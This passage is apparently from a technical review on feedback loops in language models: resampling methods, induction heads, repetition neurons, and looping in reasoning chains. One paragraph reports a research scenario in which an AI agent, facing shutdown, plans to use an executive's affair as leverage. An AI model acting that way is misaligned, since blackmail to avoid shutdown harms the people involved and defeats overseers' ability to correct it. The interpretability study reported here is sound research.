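A feature that responds to "wait" in any text is a promising candidate for a loop, because the token can reactivate it regardless of what the model is reasoning about. But inserting the token does not show that the feature makes the model write "wait". To test both halves of the loop, one could insert the token once, let the model write freely, and count how often the feature and the token return.

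### Resample from a chosen sentence

Many loops are too slow to detect one token later, and they may run through whole sentences. *Thought Anchors* measured a sentence's effect by sampling 100 endings from the text up to and including that sentence, and 100 from the text just before it, where the model had to write something else in its place. It tested a 14-billion-parameter model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One right and one wrong answer per problem gave 20 chains of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences each.

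*Thought Anchors* measures a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers with the original sentence and with a resampled replacement. A resampled sentence often repeats the original in other words, which hides the original's effect, so the paper discards replacements that are too similar. Sentences that state a plan or reconsider an earlier step had larger effects than calculations.

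An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. By this measure, calculations had the largest effect, because the method misses sentences that start a useful line of work but affect the answer only later. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal first, in its thirteenth sentence. Resampling showed a sharp rise in the chance of the right answer, 19, at that sentence, but forced answers showed no change.

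Macar and colleagues argue that researchers should always study a distribution of rollouts because a single text is one of many the model could have written. In their example, a model decides whether to interview a job applicant. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a "no" 99% of the time, but it has very little causal effect because the earlier text has already determined the decision. A single rollout, or a correlation across many, would wrongly suggest that the sentence causes the answer.

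Removing a sentence once may not be enough, since the model can write the same thing a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample each time the content returns, and define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed to get rid of it. In the blackmail scenario, an AI agent learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Statements about the agent's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them completely barely changed what the model did (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Statements of a plan to use the affair as leverage were harder to remove and had a larger effect on what the model did.

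High resilience suggests that something other than the sentence keeps producing the idea, perhaps the prompt or the earlier reasoning. If the sentence were part of a loop, removing it should make similar sentences rarer afterwards. *Thought Anchors* provides a measure for this, the probability that a given later sentence appears when the earlier one is present, minus the probability when the model wrote something different. If the two sentences are of the same kind, a positive value means that a sentence of this kind makes another more likely later.

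*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used 50 rollouts per step to estimate how much each step in a chain of reasoning changes the probability of the final answer. Two steps in one chain began by suggesting that the model might have made an error. One had no effect, while the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the chains and tried to pick out such steps did better than a simple baseline but missed many, so reading a transcript is not a substitute for resampling it.

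Du and colleagues counted only effects of at least ten percentage points, but with 50 rollouts on each side of a step, chance alone can produce a difference that large. Testing hundreds of steps separately would therefore give many false positives. Instead, they searched for jumps in the probability using all the steps together, assuming that it stays level between jumps. They kept a jump only if it was at least 95% likely to exceed ten points, and relatively few steps had such a jump.

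They also found that the answer is often likely before the reasoning starts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses that had a better than even chance of reaching the right answer at every step, including the first, rose from 24% to 61% when the model used its thinking mode. This shows that most rollouts end the same way, which could happen without a stored plan. The model may still have to write out its reasoning each time to reach the answer.

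*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) describes another way to misread these curves. Researchers often cut a chain at several points, sample short continuations, and call the first point with a high success rate a breakthrough. But a later cut leaves less work to do, so the success rate may rise only because the rest of the solution now fits within the token limit. Bulut compared each continuation with a fresh attempt that had the same total number of tokens, using 89 mathematics problems and two small models. Only 1 of the 178 problem-model pairs still showed a breakthrough. Bulut also notes that with four samples, an outcome with a true probability of 50% appears at least three times in 31% of tests.

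The same mistake is possible with loops. A behaviour that takes 500 tokens to develop will seem to begin at whichever sentence leaves just enough tokens for it. The rollouts with and without a sentence should therefore be the same length, and a batch that starts from the prompt alone shows how often the behaviour arises without any of the written text.

### Why attribution stops at a sampled token

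Tracing effects backwards with gradients, as attribution graphs do, would take much less compute than resampling, but it works only for one next token in a fixed text. A gradient measures how the result responds to a tiny change, and the sampler's choice usually does not change at all. Suppose the sampler writes "hotel" whenever a random number is below 0.67. If a feature becomes slightly more active and the threshold moves to 0.68, the model writes the same word unless the random number is between the two. The gradient is therefore zero except at the threshold, where the word changes and the gradient is undefined.

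The average over many samples does change smoothly, and there are several ways to estimate it. For one step, an analyst can add up the effect over all possible tokens, as in the earlier formula. This sum becomes impractical for longer delays because the number of possible texts grows too fast. With ten plausible tokens at each step, five steps already produce 100,000 texts.

Rollouts avoid this growth by sampling only some of the texts. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. A chain in *Thought Anchors* averages 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 endings at every sentence takes roughly 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout covers half the chain on average, the model writes about 30 million tokens to analyse one answer.

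Reinforcement learning uses a different estimator, which multiplies the outcome of each rollout by the gradient of the log-probability of its tokens and averages the results. One batch of rollouts gives an estimate for every feature. The estimate is noisy, especially for long texts, and it describes the effect of a very small change to a feature instead of a full ablation. Feeding back averaged token vectors, as Jones did, would restore the gradient, but the model would no longer be generating text in the ordinary way.

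Masking takes less compute than any of these. *Thought Anchors* blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions for each later sentence change, while keeping the text fixed. For 144 sentences, this requires processing about 600,000 tokens, a fiftieth as many as rollouts require. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) builds on this by combining many such interventions in one causal model and scoring the effect on the sentence the language model actually wrote.

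Masking leaves the text fixed, so it cannot show that a sentence led the model to write something different. In *Thought Anchors*, masking results correlated only loosely with resampling results, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Researchers found in Google's Gemma 4 that ablating a feature for a single token can be just as poor a guide to whole rollouts. An analyst could still use masking to choose which sentences to resample.

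To study a kind of sentence rather than one particular sentence, the analyst can also run fewer rollouts from each sentence. In their study of job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters and averaged the effects within each cluster. This suits a search for loops, since the same kind of sentence has to recur in a loop.

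### An example with 100 rollouts

Suppose Billy has woken up in a spaceship and the model writes, "Through the window, the stars stood still." An analyst wants to know whether this sentence helps reactivate the spaceflight feature 200 to 300 tokens later. All the counts in this example are invented.

In 100 rollouts that keep the sentence, the feature returns in 62. In 100 rollouts where the model writes a new sentence in its place, the feature returns in 45. The difference is 17 percentage points, with a standard error of:

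√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, or 3 to 31 points.

The analyst then reads the replacements and finds that 40 of them are also about space. The feature returns after 25 of those 40, but after only 20 of the other 60. The original raises the chance of a return by 29 percentage points compared with replacements about something else, with an interval of 13 to 44.

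If the analyst chose this sentence after testing all 144 sentences in a text, about seven would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none had any effect. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 144, which raises the required difference to about 3.6 standard errors. The original comparison fails this stricter test, with a difference of 2.4 standard errors, while the comparison without the 40 similar sentences just passes, at 3.7.

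To test whether the spaceflight feature acts through the cache, the analyst keeps the original sentence but ablates the feature on its tokens as the model processes them. The feature returns in 60 of 100 rollouts from this altered cache. The drop from 62 is 2 points, with an interval from −12 to 16. The test therefore gives no sign that the feature acts through the cache, but it could have missed an effect of 10 or 15 points.

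A loop also requires the feature to make sentences about space more likely. To test this, the analyst ablates the feature while the model writes the replacement sentence, and the number of replacements about space falls from 40 in 100 to 15. The feature therefore raises the chance of a space sentence by 25 percentage points, and such a sentence raises the chance of the feature's return by 29 points. Multiplying the two shows that the feature raises the chance of its own return by about 7 points through this one sentence, with an interval of roughly 2 to 12. The feature returns a third of the time even after a sentence about something else, so most of its recurrence in this story has another cause.

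## Verbatim repetition

Verbatim repetition is the easiest behaviour to test for a feedback loop, because the experimenter knows exactly which tokens should come next. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A model describing a lunar crater under greedy decoding kept repeating the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." In the Wikipedia articles the model was trained on, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

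In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues described cases in which repetition became more likely with each cycle, and called this a positive feedback loop. Xu and colleagues measured the effect in a transformer with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, inserted up to 100 copies of each into the text, and recorded the probability of every token in the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were likely at the start. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own greedy output.

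Part of the first jump may occur simply because the original sentence had no text before it, and almost any preceding text makes prediction easier. But the effect also appeared with random strings, where only an earlier copy helps predict the next token.

Because Xu and colleagues wrote the copies themselves, the rise can't come from a plan that the model stored while generating them. The experiment therefore works like the test with a clean cache, and it shows that the repeated words alone are enough to make another repetition more likely. It doesn't show which parts of the network are responsible, or why a model repeats itself the first time.

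### From one match to a loop

The best-understood copying mechanism uses induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the sequence ABCAB, which the model should continue with C. In an earlier layer, an attention head called a previous-token head adds information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also contains information about B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B uses this information to attend to C and raise its logit.

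If the sampler picks C, the same search predicts A, then B. When it reaches the third B, the model has two places to copy from, because the text contains two earlier Bs followed by C. Each further cycle adds another.

How much an extra copy helps depends on the attention head. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer. One head attended mainly to the previous copy, while another attended about equally to all the earlier ones.

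For a head that attends to every copy, a little arithmetic produces both the strengthening and the levelling off. Suppose that 200 tokens of other text come before a repeated 20-token sentence, and that a matching position gets 50 times as much weight as any other. With n copies, the share of attention on the matching positions is:

50n / (50n + 19n + 200)

With these invented numbers, the share is 19% for one copy, 42% for four and 56% for ten. It cannot exceed 50/69, about 72%, because each copy also adds 19 positions that do not match. For a head that attends only to the latest copy, the share would not grow with the number of copies.

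As the copied token becomes more likely, the entropy of the next-token distribution falls. If the copied token has one competitor and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes repetition as a low-entropy state that reinforces itself and is difficult to leave. Low entropy here means that one token has nearly all the probability, so it is not a separate cause of the repetition. With so little probability left for other tokens, the sampler rarely picks one that would break the match.

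This loop uses both routes between steps. The newest token determines what the induction head searches for, and the cache holds the earlier copies it finds. A fresh pass over the same text would rebuild everything in the cache, so the repetition doesn't require a hidden plan.

Very long repetition can also cause a model to stop repeating. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why models asked to repeat one word often break off and write unrelated text. The first token of a text normally attracts disproportionate attention, and fluent writing depends on this "attention sink". Yona and colleagues identified the circuit that produces the sink and found that long repetition disrupts it. After enough cycles, the feedback may therefore begin to disrupt repetition instead of reinforcing it.

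### Do induction heads cause the repetition?

Much of the evidence about induction heads concerns text that experimenters supplied. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models trained with an objective called HAPAX, which leaves out tokens that an induction head could have predicted, so training rewarded copying much less. On 1,000 sequences of random tokens, each given twice with the last token missing, these models' accuracy was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. In a variant of the method, it was 89% lower. Learning to copy this way therefore matters a great deal for continuing a repetition, at least when the model did not start it.

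*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested repetition in model-generated text. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui found the induction heads of Llama-3.1-8B by giving it random 50-token sequences four times in a row and measuring how strongly each head attended to the earlier copies. They then took 100 greedily generated texts that had become repetitive and switched off heads from the point where the repetition began.

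Removing the top 3% of the heads (31 heads) sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. But removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought some of the repetition back. The ablation shows that induction heads contribute to loops in the model's own text, but many other heads seem to contribute as well.

### Neurons that become active during repetition

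Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for contributors in the MLPs. They studied three English models and one Japanese model, each with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, and collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. For every neuron, they calculated:

Δ = average activation in the 30 tokens after repetition began − average activation in the 30 tokens before

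They called the neurons with the highest Δ repetition neurons. Only a few stood out. The last layer had the most, with a second, smaller peak in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2B, the four highest-scoring neurons became steadily more active as the repetition continued.

Hiraoka and Inui then intervened on 100 new texts per model. Setting the repetition neurons to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. In another 100 texts, which did not repeat, they added 1 to the neurons' activations from the 51st token on. This made more texts repetitive than adding 1 to random neurons did. Changing random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, so some of the effect probably comes from simply disturbing the network.

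One of these texts was about stainless steel kitchen sinks. After the intervention, Gemma-2B finished its sentence normally, then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying from earlier text, regardless of its content.

Together, these results come close to showing a self-exciting component. The neurons are more active in repeated text, and making them more active leads to more repeated text. But these two findings come from separate experiments. In the intervention, Hiraoka and Inui held the neurons on or off for the rest of the text, so the results don't show how much a brief burst of activity would increase the same neurons' activity one cycle later. The neurons also don't account for most of the repetition, since at least 65% of the repetitive texts stayed repetitive without them.

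The positions of induction heads and repetition neurons in the network only weakly support the idea that the heads find repeated text and then activate the neurons. In Gemma-2B, both cluster at similar depths, but the largest group of induction heads is in layer 14 and the largest group of repetition neurons is in layer 18. Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment in Pythia or Llama.

Doan and colleagues tried to settle the question by switching off the repetition neurons and the induction heads, separately and together. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples, such as "XHXH" for a pattern and "ZEWF" for no pattern, and asked it to label a new string. On five such tasks, switching off 250 repetition neurons in the late layers reduced the share of patterns the model recognised by 38 to 68 percentage points. Switching off the 31 induction heads reduced it by 53 to 77 points, and switching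 off both groups reduced it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. They conclude that the heads activate the neurons in a cascade.

The joint result doesn't support a strict cascade. If all the information ran from the heads through the neurons, breaking either part would stop it, and breaking both would do little further damage. A larger joint effect fits at least as well with two partly separate paths. One could test the cascade directly by switching off the heads, checking whether the neurons become less active, and then restoring the neurons' usual activity to see whether copying returns. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they infer each component's role only from changes in performance, and suggest tracing activations as a further check. The tasks also measure how well the model recognises a pattern in a prompt rather than how well it continues one. In generated text,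 switching off the late neurons cut repetition by up to 40%.

### Features that can cause repetition

Yao, Yang and colleagues (*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, 2025) searched for SAE features instead of neurons, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. They used published autoencoders for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To choose layers, they gave the models prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson" as the next token. They then strengthened each feature in the two most influential layers of each model, one at a time, while the model answered questions.

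Yao and colleagues used a repeat score that measures how many words in an answer occur more than once, giving more weight to frequent ones. It runs from 0, when every word is different, to 1, when every word recurs. They called a feature a repetition feature if strengthening it produced answers scoring at least 0.4. The repetition features that turned up repeatedly were mostly related to names, time or mathematics.

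The table gives the average scores on questions that ask for a list, after Yao and colleagues changed all the repetition features in one layer.

| Model and layer | Unmodified | Random features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
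| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The high scores in the fourth column are expected, because Yao and colleagues selected these features after finding that strengthening them made the models repeat words. Strengthening them together should also cause repetition. In addition, the score does not distinguish a verbatim loop from an answer that keeps mentioning the same person, so a feature for names might raise it by making the model write about names.

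More importantly for a feedback loop, the experimenters kept the features strongly active throughout each answer, so the results show that the features can cause repetition but not that the repeated words reactivate them. The same limitation applies to the Arabic feature in the one-layer model.

Deactivating the features is more informative, because it shows what they contribute when nobody is steering the model. On the list questions, it roughly halved GPT-2's score but barely changed Gemma's in this layer. On ordinary factual questions, where the models already repeated themselves less, it made almost no difference in any of the three. The comparison lacks a control that deactivates random features, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from losing these particular features. Still, it suggests that a few of them help sustain repetition that is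 already likely.

### The same repeated text from two kinds of prompt

Two texts can repeat in exactly the same way for different reasons. To study this, Mahaut and Franzon had Pythia-1.4B continue about 16,000 openings of ordinary text with greedy decoding. In 82.5% of cases, the model entered a repeating cycle, usually around 25 tokens long. They compared this natural repetition with copied repetition, in which the prompt already contained a repeated sequence. The model continued these sequences every time.

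In natural repetition, the model was confident from the early cycles on. In copied repetition, its confidence started low and rose noticeably around the second cycle. This later rise is consistent with induction heads, which need an earlier copy before they can predict anything. The early confidence in natural repetition suggests that the words were likely for some other reason. Greedy decoding may be part of that reason, because it always picks the model's most probable token, while the tokens of a sequence copied into a prompt are not chosen this way.

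In copied repetition, a few attention heads were responsible for most of the copying, and some others counteracted it more strongly with each cycle. In natural repetition, activity was spread over many heads throughout the network, and an unusual amount of attention went to tokens that carried little information. The copying heads became active only once the text was already repeating. In later cycles, the two conditions became more alike.

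Mahaut and Franzon also tracked the two kinds of repetition through training. Natural repetition appeared early and never developed a clear circuit, while the heads responsible for copied repetition specialised gradually.

Top-p sampling served as a rough version of the token-replacement test because it sometimes replaces the most likely token with another, which should end a loop that depends on exact words. Once the text contained several cycles, copied repetition usually continued with the same words, even at high values of p. Natural repetition also continued, but often with different words. In those cases the model stopped repeating one phrase and began repeating another, so the original phrase cannot have been the only cause of the repetition.

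Mahaut and Franzon suggest that natural repetition is a fallback for when the model can't retrieve anything relevant from the context. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work with a similar explanation, in which a model repeats text it has already written when it is uncertain. This would explain why repetition starts, and induction heads explain why it then becomes harder to stop.

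The evidence about attention heads comes from measuring their activity, not from ablating them, and it varies with model size. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B repeated itself after 83.1% of 1,000 openings and showed some signs of the same difference as the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Mahaut and Franzon ran Pythia-6.9B at reduced precision, however, so its results are less certain.

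### Repetition learned from training data

A rival explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training data is repetitive. Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) reviews the main evidence for this explanation. Huayang Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on texts sorted by how repetitive they were, and the models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. Reducing attention to repeated words during training weakened the effect, so the link is more than a correlation.

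This explanation is compatible with a feedback loop, because the training data may determine how readily a model copies, and the generated text may then keep the copying going. Other work in the same review found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training data determines whether induction heads form.

Vera Zúñiga tested whether training data alone determines how often a model gets stuck repeating one token by comparing models trained on the same corpus, the Pile. Each model saw only the last two tokens and always chose the most likely next one. Zúñiga started the models from 96 random pairs of tokens and counted how often they ended up repeating a single token forever. Pythia-160M did so from 43% of the pairs, but GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the same size, did so from only 5%.

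Both families often reached a newline, from 54% of the starts in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 45% in Pythia-410M. But a newline predicted another newline only in Pythia. Being easy to reach is therefore separate from being self-exciting, and models trained on the same data can share one property but not the other.

Fu, Lam and colleagues theorize that models get stuck on high-inflow words. The tokens on which models ended up in this experiment do have high inflow, but so do most common tokens. Vera Zúñiga compared each of them with 50 tokens of similar frequency and found that its inflow was unusually high in only 1 of 13 models.

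A two-token window is much shorter than the context in ordinary use, and too short for most of the matches that induction heads use in a long text. In four of six models, the self-predicting tokens disappeared when the window was extended to 16 tokens, and adding a nine-token prefix could also change the result. Pythia and GPT-Neo may also behave differently because of their tokenizers or training schedules, so we can't tell from comparing them what in the network makes the newline self-exciting.

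### Repetition in current models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, and the largest model in the ablations, which Doan and colleagues included as an extra check, has 13 billion parameters. Newer models still loop, and not only under greedy decoding. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked four of Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series, at a temperature of 0.7. The worst case was the smallest model, E2B, which looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations.

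In some of these loops, the model repeated the same short phrase verbatim until it reached the token limit. In others, only the content repeated. On one list of constellations, E2B got most of the first 47 entries right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41, while the numbers kept increasing. An induction head could produce this by matching only the full stop after each number. The fallback explanation would also predict it if the model had run out of names it could recall.

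Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the repeated token's log-probability. When they repeated the analysis on six looping texts per model, the most influential layer never matched the one they had originally selected. Even for loops on the same prompt, the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10% in the E4B model and 20% in the 31B model. Small weight edits based on these rankings reduced looping, so some of the components are causally involved, but the researchers found no sign of a single circuit behind every loop.

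The location of the effect also depended on the measure. In E2B, removing the output of layers 13 to 15 changed the probability of the repeated token most, but the best edit for preventing loops in complete answers was in layers 10 and 12. The parts of the network that produce a repeated token may therefore differ from those that determine whether a text starts to loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem in models that reason at length, where loops return to the same line of thought in different words. The paper traces this problem back to ordinary repetition.

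### Links with and without causal evidence

The strongest causal evidence is for the effect of copies already in the text on the next copy. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing only the text, and Chen and Wang used the same method on eleven newer models. Ablations of induction heads and repetition neurons show that both contribute to repetition in generated text. It is less clear how specific their contribution is, because disturbing random components sometimes had a similar effect.

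The link from induction heads to repetition neurons is inferred, as is the claim that any particular neuron or feature excites itself. Self-excitation could be tested by steering the repetition neurons for one cycle, with random neurons as a control, and then continuing from a clean cache. Ablating the repetition neurons only during the first repeated phrase would show whether they also matter when a loop starts without steering.

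## Loops in chains of thought

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and it can repeat the same reasoning there in different words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, working on a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. In the problem, the letters A to L are randomly paired into six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order, and the words are then sorted. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeatedly derived, in different words, that each word is a sorted pair. When it turned to pairs containing G, it began repeating one statement verbatim and never stopped.

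Induction heads can explain the last stage, but they don't explain the earlier circling well, because the model then had little exact text to copy. There are two main accounts of this circling. *Circular Reasoning*, from January 2026, attributes it to the text the model has already written, which acts as a premise for writing the same thing again. Pipis and colleagues attribute it to errors the model made in learning from its training data, and think that self-reinforcement only makes an existing loop harder to leave.

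### How often reasoning models loop

*Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems for studying these loops. GPT-5 wrote the problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's iteration, which approximates a root by repeatedly correcting an estimate. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about who is telling the truth, path planning and logical paradoxes. Most problems need more than 100 steps. The arithmetic ones require at most 500 decimal places, so a correct calculation always ends. The prompt includes instructions to be meticulous and skip no steps, which probably encourage long answers and give loops more chances to start.

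A model repeats a group of digits in a numerical loop and whole sentences in a statement loop. The table gives the share of LoopBench answers with each kind of loop for some of the models tested, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | open, reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | open, reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
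| Qwen3-8B | open, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | open, reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | open, pretrained only | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | open, no reasoning training | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | closed | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | closed | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6, thinking | closed | 15.0% | 1.1% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. *Circular Reasoning* tested six models through their developers' interfaces, with and without thinking. All six had more statement loops with thinking, although the largest increase was only from 1.4% to 4.9%. The gap between open and closed models is harder to interpret, because the open models shared one sampling setting while the closed ones used their default settings.

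Loops are less common in ordinary use than on LoopBench. On the 2025 AIME problems, no model looped in more than 10% of its answers, and many never looped. But some open models still looped in late 2026. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), models corrected machine transcriptions of handwriting, a task with no long reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated itself in 3.37% of outputs and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.42%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

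*Circular Reasoning* finds no significant relation between looping and model size, but its own figures suggest that statement loops become less common with size, since the larger model had fewer in both families in the table. Qwen3's numerical loops became more common with size, so combining the two kinds hides the trend. The trend is relevant to the learning-error account, which implies that a model that learns its training data better should loop less.

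### From circling to repeating

To detect reasoning that repeats itself in different words, *Circular Reasoning* averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. Sentences with similar content should fall into the same cluster even if their wording differs. In a plotted chain from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the sequence of clusters became periodic well before any sentence repeated. This result depends on the number of clusters. With only 20, almost any long chain would seem to return to the same clusters, and with thousands, sentences with the same meaning would fall into different ones.

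Words such as "But" and "Wait" also become more frequent before a statement loop. They are among the high-entropy tokens where Wang and colleagues found that an argument can change direction. In a typical passage, the model writes that it cannot solve the problem but might try something else. *Circular Reasoning* compared 50 looping chains with 50 normal ones, measuring the number of such words and how strongly later tokens attended to them. Both peaked just before the verbatim repetition began.

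The paper concludes that this attention drives the loop, because each "Wait" draws attention to earlier ones and leads to another attempt. But the researchers measured the attention without changing it. A model that is stuck for any reason will write "Wait" more often, which gives it more earlier copies to attend to, so the attention could be a result of the loop rather than its cause. Blocking attention to those words and checking whether fewer chains go on to loop would distinguish the two explanations.

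Numerical loops can start without any failed attempts. When a model writes out a square root or the result of a division as a decimal, it may correctly produce a long run of zeros or recurring digits. The recent text then consists almost entirely of a repeating pattern, and the model continues the pattern past the point where it should stop or change.

Once sentences or digits repeat exactly, the entropy of the next-token distribution falls almost to zero. *Circular Reasoning* also compared the activations on the same token in successive cycles, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph. Their cosine similarity rose to nearly 1 and the distance between them shrank to almost nothing. This is partly expected of any network that reads nearly the same text again, so these measurements describe a loop well but are little help in explaining how it began. The same limitation applies to the paper's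 classifiers, which used activations to distinguish looping text from normal text with more than 99% accuracy.

*Circular Reasoning* attributes the loop's persistence to where the model's attention goes. Most of it falls on the first few tokens (the attention sinks) and on roughly the last 128, so a plot of attention against position looks like a V. This works well in normal reasoning, but when the last 128 tokens are all part of a repeated passage, most of the attention that doesn't go to the sinks goes to copies of that passage, which makes another copy more likely. Attention to copies further back also grew as the loop went on. The V shape also appears in normal text, so it doesn't explain why a loop starts.

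### A warning from hidden states

If circling precedes repetition, a monitor could stop a chain before it locks. *Circular Reasoning* trained a linear classifier to give each sentence a score xᵢ, which is positive when the sentence's activations look more like a loop than like normal reasoning. Single sentences are unreliable, so the monitor adds up the scores using a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, a standard way to detect a lasting change in a noisy signal:

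Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score of normal sentences. The monitor raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Suppose r is −1, the threshold is 2, and an alarm requires the sum to be above the threshold at three sentences. If six sentences score −1.2, 0.5, −1.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum after each is 0, 1.5, 1.1, 2.4, 4.0 and 5.4. The sum is above 2 from the fourth sentence on, so the alarm comes at the sixth. The second sentence raised the sum only to 1.5, and the third lowered it to 1.1.

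Across eight models under greedy decoding, the monitor caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated. The average warning came 37 to 51 sentences early, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. The monitor also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal chains. Without the requirement that the sum stay high, it caught 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms on 40% to 62% of normal chains.

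The monitor's false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice, although *Circular Reasoning* calls it low. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the monitor caught 76% of loops and wrongly flagged 28% of normal chains. If 5 chains in 100 loop, it will flag about 4 of those and 27 of the others, so only one alarm in eight will be correct. Stopping every flagged chain would therefore interrupt a lot of useful reasoning.

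It is also unclear to what extent the monitor detects a loop that is forming, rather than hard problems or tasks on which models often loop. Greedy decoding gives one chain per problem, so the looping and normal chains came from different problems. Sampling many chains for the same problem and comparing those that loop with those that don't would remove this difference.

### Loops that begin with errors in learning

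Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, sampling 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times, a test that catches only verbatim loops.

The main evidence that imperfect learning contributes to looping is a comparison between a student model and its teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to reason from chains of thought written by QwQ-32B, a process called distillation. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the difference must come from what the student failed to learn. Two other results fit this explanation. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1,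 the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

How would a failure to learn produce a loop, rather than just a wrong answer? Pipis and colleagues give a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose the training text contains n kinds of situation, all equally common. In each one, the writer takes an easy step with probability p, such as restating a known fact, and otherwise takes the one hard step that makes progress there. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives the easy step probability q₀ and the hard steps q₁ to qₙ, its average log-likelihood is:

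p ln q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) × Σᵢ ln qᵢ

The training objective is to maximize this. It is largest when each step's probability equals its overall frequency, so q₀ = p and each qᵢ = (1 − p)/n (the paper's Proposition 3.1).

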